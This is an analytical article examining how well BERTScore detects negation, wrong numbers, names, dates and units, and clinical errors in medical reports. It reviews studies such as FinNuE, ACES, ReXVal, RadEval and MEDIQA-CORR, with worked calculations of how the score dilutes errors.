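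I'd expect the problem to persist, for two reasons.

ModernBERT was also trained to fill in hidden words, so it should still give opposites similar vectors. BERTScore would also still average over tokens, so one reversed token would have little effect on the score of a long text. A new encoder could do better if a negation shifted the vectors of the surrounding words much more than a paraphrase does, but the DeBERTa result suggests that training on NLI isn't enough to achieve this.

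### Is a negated sentence similar to the original?

Defenders of BERTScore can reply that it measures similarity, and that a sentence and its negation have the same topic, the same people and nearly the same words. On this view, a high score in these tests is correct, and detecting contradictions requires a different tool.

Some human ratings support this. *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (2022) takes its negation examples from SICK, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for relatedness. Negated pairs scored about 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5. But the ratings depend on what people are asked to judge. In Leung and colleagues' data, where the top rating means that two texts are equivalent, "You should do it" and "You should never do it" got a 1.

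The defence also can't explain why BERTScore often scores a negation higher than a paraphrase. A paraphrase has both the topic and the meaning of the original, so it should be at least as similar as a negation on any definition of similarity.

A high score also does not reliably show that two texts share a topic. Leung and colleagues give the example of "What is the difference between a stock and a bond?" and "What is the difference between a mode and a scale?" The first question is about finance and the second is about music, and people rated the pair 0. BERTScore gave it .94 because the two questions share most of their words. Much of the apparent topic similarity in these scores is therefore similarity of wording.

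Chen and Eger object to similarity as a goal. They compare the reference "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine" with the candidate "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia", which is similar in almost every respect but useless as a translation. They argue that a good candidate and its reference should entail each other, which a sentence and its negation can never do. In their view, better token matching won't solve the problem, because the metric would still measure similarity.

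That goes a little far, since BERTScore tracks translation quality fairly well when the candidates differ in many ways. But the defence holds only for people who report BERTScore as a measure of similarity. Its designers tested it against human ratings of translation quality, and many later evaluations have used it as evidence that a text is accurate. For that purpose, a sentence that means the opposite of the reference should score below a correct one.

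## Does it notice a wrong number, date or name?

BERTScore usually falls when a text contains a wrong number, date or name, but it falls only a little, and a harmless change of wording or format often lowers it more. The metric's designers noticed this themselves. In an appendix to the original paper, Zhang and colleagues took 560 machine translations from German into English and ranked them by similarity to their references, using human ratings, BERTScore and BLEU in turn. They then printed examples on which the rankings disagreed sharply. Four of them involve a fact or a number (rank 1 is the most similar):

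| Reference | Candidate | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the German language" | "English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "On Monday night" | "in the night of Tuesday" | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| "5ft 11in tall" | "1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| "up to 30,000 jobs" | "jobs up to 30.000" | 119 | 39 | 441 |

In the first example, the obstacle to finding work is poor German in the reference and poor English in the candidate. People ranked this translation third from the bottom, but BERTScore put it in the top quarter. The rankings were similar for the example that confuses Monday and Tuesday. The third candidate is correct, since 5ft 11in is 1.80 metres. People put it in the top quarter, but BERTScore ranked it tenth from the bottom.

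BERTScore does well on the fourth example, where thirty thousand is written in the German style, with a full stop, in the candidate. It ranked the candidate far higher than BLEU did. But the same tolerance could hide an error. An English reader takes "2.500" to mean two and a half, so a candidate with "2.500" where the reference has "2,500" could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still match well.

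Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore and BLEU both have difficulty detecting factual errors. They chose these examples because the rankings disagreed, so the list shows which errors can go undetected but not how often. Each pair also differs in more than the wrong fact. The candidate about English is ungrammatical, which probably lowered its human rating, and the one about height rewords the rest of a short sentence, which would lower its BERTScore even without the conversion.

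### How a number reaches the encoder

BERT's tokenizer works from a fixed vocabulary. Short, common numbers such as "4" and "40" have their own entries, and the tokenizer splits longer or rarer ones, so "3.56" becomes "3", "." and "56". The encoder then looks up a vector for each token, so the vector for "40" isn't built from a 4 and a 0, just as the vector for "cat" isn't built from its letters.

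Any information about size in these vectors must therefore come from the encoder's training texts. Some probably does, because numbers of similar size, such as years or ages, often appear in similar contexts. But "4" and "40" fit equally well into "Revenue increased by __%", so their vectors can end up close together, as those of "hot" and "cold" can.

The scoring formula itself doesn't compare the sizes of numbers. It doesn't subtract 4 from 40 or recombine "3", "." and "56" into one quantity. It also ignores position, so each piece of "3.56%" has an identical counterpart in "56.3%", and the score can drop only because the embedding of each piece depends on its context.

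Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, a study of BERTScore on financial text, scored three versions of one short sentence against each other:

| Pair of sentences | Difference | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue increased by 3.56%." and "Revenue increased by 4%." | 0.44 points | .9639 |
| "Revenue increased by 4%." and "Revenue increased by 40%." | 36 points | .9764 |

The tenfold error gets the higher score. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because the tokenizer breaks numbers into isolated digits and greedy matching pairs "4" with "40" based on their shared digit. They don't test this explanation, and it fits poorly with the tokens they print, in which "4" and "40" are both single tokens. An encoder that looks up one vector for "40" gets no direct information that the number contains a 4.

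The number of tokens offers a simpler explanation. The sentence with "3.56%" has eight tokens and the other two have six. In the first pair, "3", the decimal point and "56" all need partners in a sentence whose only number is "4". In the second pair, only one token differs. If the other five matched perfectly, the similarity of "4" and "40" would be

1 − 6 × (1 − .9764) ≈ .86

BERTScore's encoder gives two numbers in the same position similar vectors. Their similarity is probably higher than the drop in score implies, since changing the number also shifts its neighbours' vectors a little. The score drops further when one of the numbers is written with more tokens. Comparing "4%" with both "5%" and "40%" would help to show whether the extra tokens or the larger difference in value causes this, because all three sentences have the same number of tokens.

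### A test on financial sentences

To find out how general the problem is, Huang and colleagues built a perturbation test from 9,227 sentences containing numbers. The sentences came from financial posts on social media, financial news, and the annual reports of 55 US-listed companies, the five largest in each of eleven sectors. The team changed one number at a time, in two ways, and left the rest of the sentence alone.

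The first was random. For each number they made nine variants by raising or lowering it, usually by up to 100 percent for prices and percentages and by up to 30 days for dates. The second followed seven rules:

| Rule | Original | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the date | Sep. 28, 2025 | Sep. 28, 2029 |
| Convert the duration | 1 week | 7 days; 1 month |
| Add a decimal | 3.5 | 3.56 |
| Shift a fraction | 0.25 | 0.37; 0.13 |
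| Change the scale | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Turn millions into billions | 110 million | 0.11 billion |
| Edit the last digit | 110 | 1100; 11 |

The language model GPT-4o-mini then screened the results for impossible dates and implausible values, which left 14,651 sets of random variants and 23,730 sets of rule-based ones. Two tests compare variants of the same sentence. The first checks whether BERTScore gives a higher score to the variant whose number is closest to the original than to the one whose number is farthest. The second uses Kendall's tau to measure how well BERTScore ranks all the variants by distance from the original. The third test scores two different sentences, each against one of its own variants, and checks whether the pair with the smaller numerical change gets the higher score.

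The researchers used two encoders, the standard uncased BERT and FinBERT, a BERT model with further training on financial documents.

| Test | Changes | BERT | FinBERT | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest against farthest | random | 92.1% | 91.9% | 50% |
| | rule-based | 83.1% | 84.3% | 50% |
| Ranking all variants (tau) | random | .54 | .53 | 0 |
| | rule-based | .34 | .36 | 0 |
| Across two sentences | random | 67.3% | 67.7% | 50% |
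| | rule-based | 48.2% | 48.6% | 50% |

FinBERT does not do meaningfully better than BERT, and the differences are less than two points throughout. Huang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore largely ignores numerical magnitude, but the results for single sentences don't support so strong a claim.

### Distance within one sentence

BERTScore picks the closer number 92 percent of the time, far better than chance, so it responds to numerical distance when the rest of the sentence stays the same. A tau of .54 means that, ignoring ties, it puts two variants in the right order about 77 percent of the time.

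The first test is fairly easy, however. If the random shifts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the closest of nine averages a change of 10 percent and the farthest a change of 90 percent. The score may also succeed without representing size, because a small change often leaves part of a long number intact. For example, "1,250" and "1,248" share a first token and a comma, while "1,250" and "2,400" share only the comma. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from any information about magnitude in the vectors.

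Performance drops with the rule-based changes, but this may be partly due to how the correct answers were defined. Huang and colleagues define distance as the absolute difference between two values, and they count the value of both "15%" and "15M" as 15, so units are ignored. Taken literally, this puts "7 days" at a distance of 6 from "1 week" and "1 month" at a distance of 0. BERTScore would have to score the wrong duration higher than the right one to be counted as correct. The paper describes no unit conversion that would prevent this, though the code might include one.

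The last-digit rule has a milder version of the problem. It turns 110 into 11 or 1100, and 11 counts as much closer in the key because it differs by 99 instead of 990. Both are tenfold errors, so an accountant might well consider them equally bad. It's unclear how many of BERTScore's failures come from cases like these.

### Distance across sentences

The cross-sentence results look worst, and the absolute difference is hardest to defend there. Suppose one candidate changes a share price from $2 to $8 and another changes a price from $1,000 to $1,010. The differences are $6 and $10, so under the key the first pair should score higher, although its price has quadrupled and the other has risen by 1 percent. Relative differences would reverse the order. The absolute difference makes more sense for percentages, since a reader would usually care about a two-point gap between growth rates.

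Sentence length also interferes. Suppose that a small change gives a token whose best match is .95 in a ten-token sentence, and a large change gives one whose best match is .85 in a forty-token sentence. If all the other tokens match perfectly, the scores are

small change: 1 − .05/10 = .995

large change: 1 − .15/40 = .996

The larger error gets the higher score even though the encoder orders the two numbers correctly, so the 48 percent figure is weak evidence about how the vectors represent numbers.

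The test is better evidence about BERTScore as people use it. Anyone who applies one cut-off to many sentences, or treats a higher score as a smaller error, is comparing scores across sentences. The test suggests that such comparisons are a poor guide to the size of a numerical mistake.

Neither encoder is RoBERTa-large, the default for English, so the percentages may not carry over to the most common setup. All three tests also compare one altered number with another, so none of them includes a correct paraphrase. Someone checking a summary of company accounts will often want any wrong figure, however small the error, to score below a correct rewording. Chen and Eger's test is closer to that need. It compared paraphrases with near-copies, including some with wrong numbers, and existing metrics mostly did badly on it.

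### Names and dates in translation

The translation tests show the same small drops in BERTScore. In one example from Karpinska and colleagues, the Chinese consulate in Houston opens in 1997 instead of 1979. In another, the television presenter Stephen Colbert becomes John Oliver. The researchers kept the replacements plausible, so a month stayed between 1 and 12. On their scale of score drops, a wrong number measured .044. Tokenizing the sentence, a formatting change they class as a minor error, measured .26, about six times as much.

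BERTScore isn't unusual in this. A wrong number lowered scores on the other metrics built on language models by .0038 to .07. Training on human ratings doesn't necessarily help. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that wrong numbers and names kept appearing when COMET, which is trained on such ratings, chose among candidate translations.

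The encoders are partly why BERTScore can miss such errors. He et al., whose automated search found changes such as "seven" to "eight" that raised the score slightly, cite earlier work showing that BERT is insensitive to names. As with opposites, the unchanged context can keep the vector of a replaced name close to the original's. The tokenizer also affects how much a replaced name lowers the score, since a rare surname split into four pieces contributes four poor matches to the average, while a common first name contributes one.

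The 2022 edition of *ACES*, a collection of 36,476 translation examples in 146 language pairs, varies how much help the metric gets from the wording. For the reference "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album", it has three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album" | The correct candidate, with "Garza" for "Madonna" |
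| 2 | The same as in level 1 | The reference, with "Garza" for "Madonna" |
| 3 | "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though" | The reference, with "Garza" for "Madonna" |

Level 1 resembles the design of Karpinska and colleagues, in which the error is the only difference between the candidates. Level 3 resembles Hanna and Bojar's hard setting, in which the wrong candidate nearly copies the reference. The collection treats numbers in the same way. For dates, the correct candidate abbreviates the month and the wrong one names a different month. If the reference has "November", for example, the correct candidate has "Nov." and the wrong one has "August".

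*ACES* groups these tests with others on unit conversions, made-up words and hallucinations from real translation systems, and reports results for the whole group of 10,270 examples. Its measure is the share of examples on which a metric scores the correct candidate higher, minus the share on which it doesn't.

| Metric | Result for the group | Correct candidate preferred |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −.420 | 29% |
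| BERTScore | −.058 | 47% |
| COMET (2022 version) | .461 | 73% |
| MetricX (best version) | .713 | 86% |

BERTScore was roughly at chance on these errors. MetricX, a large language model trained on human feedback about translations and other texts, showed that most of them are detectable in principle. The 2022 version of COMET did far better than the 2020 version, which scored .016.

BERTScore's results vary widely around the average. On the made-up words, it scored .790 for German to English and −.678 for four language pairs involving Japanese or Korean. Its results for names, numbers and dates could also be well above or below −.058.

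### Units and doses

Unit conversions are a hard case for any method that matches tokens. In an example from *ACES*, the reference describes water flowing over a section of levee "100 feet wide". The correct candidate has "30.5 metres", the wrong one has "100 metres", and they are otherwise identical. Both contain "metres", which is a good match for "feet", but only the wrong candidate shares "100" with the reference. The correct number is split into several tokens that have no exact match. BERTScore should therefore nearly always score the wrong candidate higher. In a second version of the test, the wrong candidate has "30.5 feet", which also gives it one more exact match than the correct one.

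BERTScore can't be expected to pass this test, which *ACES* says is beyond current translation systems and metrics. But the same reasoning explains the low rank of the sentence about the man who was 1.80 metres tall, and it applies to other correct variants, such as "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15". BERTScore may penalise a correct number in a different format more than a wrong number in the expected format.

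The two mistakes could easily occur together with doses. If the reference dose is "500 mg", then "0.5 g" is correct and "500 g" is a thousandfold overdose. But "500 g" keeps the number and changes only the unit, so by the argument about feet and metres it should score higher than "0.5 g".

Published tests of doses or units from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the closest ones use radiology reports. In spine MRI reports, *Beyond Fluency* (2026) found that swapping anatomical locations, an error much like a wrong name, lowered BERTScore by 5.3 percent on average, while paraphrasing lowered it by 6.6 percent. *CTest-Metric* (2026) put errors into CT reports and found that BERTScore F1 fell by only about .02 even with several errors in a report, the smallest drop among the metrics compared. Neither figure isolates dose or unit errors, so the nearest measurement is still the .044 for wrong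 numbers in translated sentences, which comes from news and general informational text.

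## How does it behave on medical text?

Medical text is hard for BERTScore because reports on different patients share much of their wording, and one word can change the treatment. In published tests, BERTScore has some value for choosing between several reports on the same patient. But the score barely changes when a conclusion is reversed, and it can be high simply because every report follows the same template.

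### Stock phrases and single words

Doctors build many reports from stock phrases. Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation*, filtered normal chest X-rays out of their data by searching for phrases such as "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", "no acute cardiopulmonary process" and "no acute pulmonary findings". Their list has at least a dozen variants of this message. Two healthy patients can therefore have almost identical reports, and a sick patient's report can differ from a healthy patient's by a single clause.

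Opposites such as "left" and "right", or "systolic" and "diastolic", appear in similar sentences, so the encoder gives them similar vectors. A systolic heart murmur is often harmless, while a diastolic one usually needs investigation, but BERTScore would give a high score to two reports that differ only in that word.

A long, rare drug or disease name is split into several tokens, so getting one wrong may lower the score more than writing "left" instead of "right". The size of the drop depends on the name's spelling, not on the danger to the patient.

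On medical text, BERTScore has an advantage over metrics that count matching words, because clinicians can state the same finding in many ways. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review, gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung". These mean the same thing but share only the word "no", so BLEU is low, while BERTScore could be high. The review still recommends BERTScore only as a complement to other measures, because it may reward plausible statements that are wrong.

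### Conclusions from reversed evidence

A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies on one question and draws an overall conclusion. For *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) collected 81 published meta-analyses from 24 medical specialties and had language models write the conclusions. In one condition, a model received a meta-analysis's title and the abstracts of all the studies it pooled, a median of 11. In another, the researchers first negated the factual claims in every abstract, so a model that relied on the abstracts would reach a false conclusion.

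The researchers had three large language models grade each conclusion against the published one from 0 to 5, using a rubric, and averaged the grades. They also computed BERTScore F1 between the two conclusions.

| Model | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, negated abstracts | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 3.16 | 1.01 | .855 | .845 |
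| O4 Mini | 2.79 | 1.19 | .835 | .840 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 1.00 | .840 | .843 |
| Gemma 27B | 2.58 | 0.98 | .840 | .840 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.72 | 1.03 | .840 | .845 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 2.56 | 1.00 | .840 | .845 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 2.55 | 1.17 | .840 | .842 |

The judges' average score fell for every model, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. BERTScore fell for one model, stayed the same for another and rose for the other five, and every change was smaller than the standard errors of about .01. The judges also gave lower scores to conclusions written from negated abstracts than to those the same models wrote from the title alone, which averaged 1.3 to 2.1. So the models had followed the false evidence even where they could have done better by guessing from the title.

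Nine people with medical or biological training, including three pharmacists, also graded conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses, with three people grading each conclusion. Their average grades correlated with the judges' at .65 to .81, depending on the model and condition, and were .10 to .31 points higher. On a single conclusion, the two could differ by well over a point. The annotators graded only Gemma and MedGemma and saw no conclusions from negated abstracts, so only the judges' grades show the fall from 3.16 to 1.01. That fall is far larger than the average difference between judges and people, though, and it is averaged over 81 cases.

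The annotators confirmed a smaller difference that BERTScore missed. They graded the conclusions Gemma wrote from true abstracts about one point higher than those it wrote from memory, and the judges graded them 0.8 points higher. BERTScore was slightly lower for the conclusions from the abstracts (.840) than for those from memory (.845).

The narrow scale explains part of this. If the encoder was RoBERTa-large, the default for English, a raw .855 is about .14 after rescaling, and .845 is about .08. Even the best conclusions would then have scored only slightly higher against the published ones than random sentences score against each other. The models wrote freely, so most of their words already differed from the reference, and a reversed claim could lower the score only a little further. In perturbation tests, the altered text starts as a copy of the reference, so its score can only fall.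 Free writing is much closer to how people use the metric on medical summaries, so this result is more worrying than another test on near-copies would be.

### What radiologists counted

Radiology has the most direct evidence on how BERTScore relates to clinical errors. In 2023 Feiyang Yu and colleagues built ReXVal, a dataset of errors that radiologists found in chest X-ray reports. According to Calamida and colleagues, it contains 50 X-ray studies, each with the original report and four candidates. Each candidate scored highly on a particular metric: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity (which compares 14 labelled findings) or RadGraph F1 (which compares medical entities and their relations). Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate and marked each error as clinically significant or not. The error categories included false findings, omitted findings, and findings with the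 wrong location or severity.

BERTScore did fairly well on medical text. Yu and colleagues found that RadGraph F1 agreed best with radiologists, followed by BERTScore, BLEU and CheXbert. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a systematic review, also describes BERTScore and RadGraph F1 as the more reliable of the metrics in that study.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *ReEvalMed* that the radiologists agreed poorly with each other. On the candidates that BERTScore had selected, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts of significant errors ranged from .26 to .54, depending on the category. For insignificant errors, it ranged from −.04 to .32. If the counts are mostly noise, no metric can track them well.

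The objection is weaker when a study averages the six counts. If two raters correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of the mean of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With six raters and *r* = .40, the reliability of the averaged counts of significant errors is 2.4 / 3 = .80. Over the range above, it runs from about .68 to .88, so the averages are fairly steady. Calamida and colleagues averaged the counts this way and found that RadCliQ, a metric built from several others, correlated with the totals at .68 on the candidates that BERTScore had selected. That correlation would be hard to achieve if the counts were mostly noise.

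BERTScore did less well in a later comparison. *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 chest X-ray reports, all written by one older system, in which two radiologists had counted errors of eight kinds. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the total number of errors.

| Metric | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (runs of up to four words) | .119 | .073 |
| RadGraph F1 | .174 | .124 |
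| BLEU (runs of up to two words) | .185 | .127 |
| RadCliQ | .202 | .159 |
| BERTScore | .258 | .190 |
| RaTEScore | .354 | .265 |
| CheXbert | .387 | .290 |
| GREEN | .419 | .315 |
| QAScore | .451 | .391 |

BERTScore beat BLEU again, but it explains only about 7 percent of the variation in error counts (.258 squared). The metrics ranked above it all assess medical content. RaTEScore matches medical entities, GREEN uses a language model to list the errors, and QAScore, designed by Shi and colleagues, uses one to answer clinical questions from the report. With 100 reports, a correlation of .26 has a 95 percent interval from roughly .06 to .43, so the order of neighbouring metrics could easily change with a different sample.

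The order of the rows may also depend on the software. Shi and colleagues found rank correlations of .17 for RadGraph F1, .22 for RadCliQ and .25 for BERTScore. Calamida and colleagues had earlier analysed what appears to be the same set of 100 reports and found .28 for RadGraph F1 and .33 for RadCliQ, which would put both metrics ahead of BERTScore.

### Harmful and harmless edits

Error counts on real reports combine many kinds of difference, so Li and colleagues used a perturbation test to separate them. They had a language model rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing only one thing at a time, such as location, size, severity or negation. In half of the 400 resulting pairs, the change would matter to a clinician, as when a 3 cm mass becomes 8 cm or fractures move from the left ribs to the right. In the other half it would not, as when "retrocardiac" becomes "behind the heart". Clinicians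 reviewed every pair.

A good metric should be low for the harmful changes and high for the harmless ones. BERTScore F1, on a scale of 100, did the reverse:

| What changed | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Location, stated wrongly or reworded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Severity, stated wrongly or reworded | 99.2 | 90.0 |
| Size or distance | 99.1 | 93.8 |
| Negation | 97.7 | 88.9 |
| All twelve aspects | 97.3 | 93.0 |

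Most of the other metrics also scored harmful changes higher than harmless ones, often by a wider margin than BERTScore did. BLEU averaged 78.5 for harmful changes and 41.9 for harmless ones, and RadGraph F1 averaged 81.4 and 58.6. Only CheXbert and GREEN scored the harmless changes higher, by less than three points.

The experiment's design exaggerates these gaps. For the harmful pairs, Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report, so that the error was the main difference. For the harmless pairs, they often cut the text down to the part that had changed, so that metrics wouldn't score high merely because the rest matched. As with wrong numbers in sentences of different lengths, text length alone can reverse the order. A harmful swap that leaves one token with a match of .85 in a 60-token report scores .9975 if everything else matches perfectly. A harmless rewording that leaves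 two tokens with matches of .90 scores .975 in an eight-token fragment but .9967 in a 60-token report, where the gap almost vanishes. The experiment shows that BERTScore responds to the share of the text that changes, but not that it scores dangerous errors higher than harmless rewordings in texts of equal length.

A smaller test by the same team had a similar result. They altered each of four reports at five levels of severity: stylistic changes, minor factual errors, one serious error, several serious errors, and contradictions within the report. A good metric's score would fall at every step. On all the metrics, scores fell from stylistic changes to minor errors and from one serious error to several, but rose from minor errors to one serious error and from several serious errors to contradictions. The minor errors had altered more words than the single serious error, and a contradiction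 could take just one inserted sentence.

### One patient or many

One radiology dataset has produced two opposite results about BERTScore. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 208 sections of chest X-ray reports, of which 148 were detailed findings and 60 were impressions, the short summaries at the end of a report. Three report generators each wrote a candidate for every section, and radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in all 624 candidates.

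The researchers then computed Kendall's tau between each metric and the error counts in two ways. The pooled analysis compares all candidates with each other, including those for different patients. The within-study analysis compares only the three candidates for the same section. A good metric should have a negative tau, since higher scores should go with fewer errors.

| Metric | Pooled | Within study |
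|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −.183 | −.195 |
| BERTScore | −.027 | −.160 |
| BLEU | .034 | −.153 |

When the data were pooled, BERTScore had no detectable relation to the number of serious errors (95 percent interval −.085 to .032). Within a study, it ranked second among all the metrics, and on the impressions alone it ranked first, at −.225.

Both results can be true, because nearly all of the pooled comparisons are between different patients. The 624 candidates form 194,376 pairs, and only 624 of those pairs, or 0.3 percent, belong to the same study. A made-up example with two patients shows how the answers can come apart:

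| Patient | Errors in three candidates | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, short impression | 0, 1, 2 | .90, .88, .86 |
| B, long findings | 3, 4, 5 | .95, .93, .91 |

For each patient, every extra error lowers the score, so all six within-patient comparisons are right. But each of B's candidates has more errors and a higher score than any of A's, so all nine comparisons across patients are wrong. Tau is −1 within each patient and (9 − 6) / 15 = +.20 when the patients are pooled.

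Differences in length could explain this pattern in the real data. A long findings section can contain more errors, and it also gives each token more possible matches, which raises the score. In a short impression, one unexpected word has a large effect on the average. Xu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but BLEU shows the same pattern, so the cause isn't specific to embeddings. GREEN detects errors directly, and its two figures are almost the same.

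The two analyses fit different uses. A developer who tests three systems on the same patients to see which makes fewer errors is making within-study comparisons. A hospital that flags risky reports with a score cut-off is comparing reports on different patients, and BERTScore was no help for that.

Even the favourable figure, a tau of −.160, is modest. Leaving ties aside, it means that BERTScore picks the candidate with fewer serious errors about 58 times in 100, compared with about 60 for GREEN. Neither BERTScore (−.008) nor any other metric tracked insignificant errors. For findings in the wrong place, BERTScore had the strongest tau of any metric, but it was only −.068, with an interval that includes zero. It more closely tracked whether radiologists marked a report as badly written (−.251), so part of its success within studies may come from detecting clumsy prose.

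BERTScore can also rank last a system that clinical metrics rank first. Xu and colleagues ran six report generators on 2,347 findings sections from MIMIC-CXR, a large public set of chest X-rays. CheXagent, a model trained for chest X-rays, came first on RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore but last on BERTScore, scoring 39.0 while the others scored 47.6 to 54.2. The same happened on a smaller set from another hospital. These comparisons include no ranking by radiologists, so they don't show which metric was right.

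### Scoring the correction of one term

Some benchmarks test whether systems can find and correct a single wrong term. MEDIQA-CORR, a 2024 competition, gave systems clinical texts that were either correct or contained one error, such as a wrong diagnosis, drug or infectious organism. A system had to decide whether there was an error, find the sentence containing it and write a corrected version. The dataset, described in *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), has 3,848 texts. Most come from medical exam questions into which annotators wrote a wrong answer, and 488 are real hospital notes.

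The organisers scored the corrected sentence against a reference sentence by averaging three metrics: ROUGE-1 (which counts shared words), BLEURT, and BERTScore with a large DeBERTa encoder trained on natural language inference. Seventeen teams took part. According to *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025), the top three teams scored .789, .787 and .781.

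The evidence for this choice comes from a different task, the automatic writing of medical notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a 2023 study of that task when they say that the metrics correlate highly with human judgments on clinical texts. *PromptMind Team at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (2024) cites the same study as its reason for averaging, since combinations of metrics did better there than single ones. Another competing team's paper, *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (2024), describes the average as "best aligned with human judgement". *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) goes further, saying that the metrics correlate well with expert judgments on "clinical text correction".

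An overall correlation is weak evidence of how a metric handles any one kind of error, and a correction may differ from the original sentence in only one term. *MedGuards* (2026), which presents a system for the same task, notes that these metrics agree weakly with experts when factual accuracy and specialised terms are critical.

A simple check would be to submit every wrong sentence unchanged. Nobody seems to have published that baseline, but word overlap gives a rough estimate of it. The examples below come from Ben Abacha and colleagues and from *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025), a similar benchmark in Japanese and English.

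| Error | Reference correction | Words shared | ROUGE-1 of an uncorrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aortic stenosis, in a 24-word sentence | hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 22 of 24 | .92 |
| Doxycycline is prescribed after physical exam | Itraconazole is prescribed after physical exam | 5 of 6 | .83 |
| Methotrexate is given | Prednisone is given | 2 of 3 | .67 |
| Fecal occult blood test is completed | The patient is referred for an endoscopy | only "is" | .15 |

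In the first case, the copy could match the winning team's average of .789, which requires the three metrics to add up to 2.37. ROUGE-1 is .92. A reasonable guess for BERTScore is .85, since Koch and colleagues found rescaled averages of .81 to .86 for negated news texts with a similar encoder. BLEURT would then need to be only .60. The copy would score very badly on the last example, so its average over the test set depends on how many corrections change one term and how many rewrite the sentence.

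A correct answer in other words can score below the uncorrected sentence. Ben Abacha and colleagues also had two doctors attempt the task. In the first case, one doctor gave the right diagnosis but reordered the examination findings and left some out. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, gives that correction about .86 and the sentence that still names the wrong disease .92. In another case, the reference names Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and several models wrote X-linked agammaglobulinemia, which is the same disease. There the right answer scores higher, but only about .94 to .86.

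The doctors checked 569 of the 925 test texts and found the wrong sentence about equally often, 65.9 and 66.8 percent of the time. The first doctor's corrections, which were longer, averaged .47 on BERTScore, while the second's averaged .73. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the language models at finding errors, averaged .10, partly because it added explanations to its corrections. Ben Abacha and colleagues also say the metrics miss medical synonyms. The large gap between two doctors who found errors about equally well suggests that the score depends heavily on how closely a correction follows the reference's style.

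Iwase and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to a single reference doesn't directly measure whether a correction is clinically correct, sufficient or safe. In one of their cases, a woman with advanced cancer tells her doctor that she wants to end it all. In the reference, the doctor asks about her feelings. GPT-5 wrote that the doctor first assessed her risk of suicide, which is defensible but shares little wording with the reference. The competition's format remains popular, and *MedErrBench* (2026), which covers English, Chinese and Arabic, also reports BERTScore for corrections.

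### High scores from a template

A report generator can also get a high BERTScore by learning a template. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) trained a small language model on 487 brain scans to turn structured findings, such as tumour type and location, into a short impression. Its BERTScore F1 on 141 test cases was .9513.

An earlier version of the manuscript concluded that this method produces clinically coherent impressions. Alshamlan withdrew the conclusion because the study had no baseline for the score, such as an untrained model, a fixed template or a retrieved report. The score was also suspiciously high, given that another group had reported .8054 for a larger model trained on 21,152 real hospital reports. Alshamlan thinks the more likely reason is that the inputs followed a template and the target impressions came from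 the same annotations, which made the task close to a mechanical rewrite.

The comparison with .8054 holds only if both groups used the same encoder and settings, but the missing baseline is a problem either way. Suppose that an impression has 40 tokens, of which 34 belong to the template and six describe the patient. If a model gets all six wrong and their best matches average .85, the raw score is

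1 − (6/40) × .15 = .978

This is higher than .9513, even though every fact about the patient is wrong. Scoring each candidate against another patient's reference would give a custom baseline that shows how much of the score comes from the template.

Models that favour normal findings score especially well against templated reports. Shi and colleagues found that current report generators have a strong bias towards calling findings absent. When most references consist of stock phrases for a normal scan, such a model will match most of the wording even while missing the patients who are ill.

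Alshamlan's model also sometimes invented tumour sizes in millimetres or centimetres, although the software that supplied its findings had measured only in pixels. The invented sizes looked like real ones, and Alshamlan noticed them by reading the outputs.

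## Can the metric be adjusted to weigh critical terms?

In a templated report, BERTScore gives words about the patient no more weight than boilerplate. One fix is to give important words more weight, and another is to choose an encoder that places words with opposite meanings further apart. Both keep BERTScore's token matching, and some evidence supports both, but the gains in published tests are small.

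A small extension of the dilution formula shows how much a repair has to achieve. Suppose that a candidate copies its reference except for one wrong critical term. The term carries a share *w* of the total weight, and its best match has a similarity of *s*. If everything else matches perfectly and the baseline is *b*, the rescaled score falls by

*w* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b*)

In the plain score, each token's weight *w* is one divided by the number of tokens. Giving critical terms more weight raises their *w*, which counters dilution, and a better encoder lowers *s*, the similarity between the terms that differ. Rescaling only divides score differences by 1 − *b*, so it can't change a ranking.

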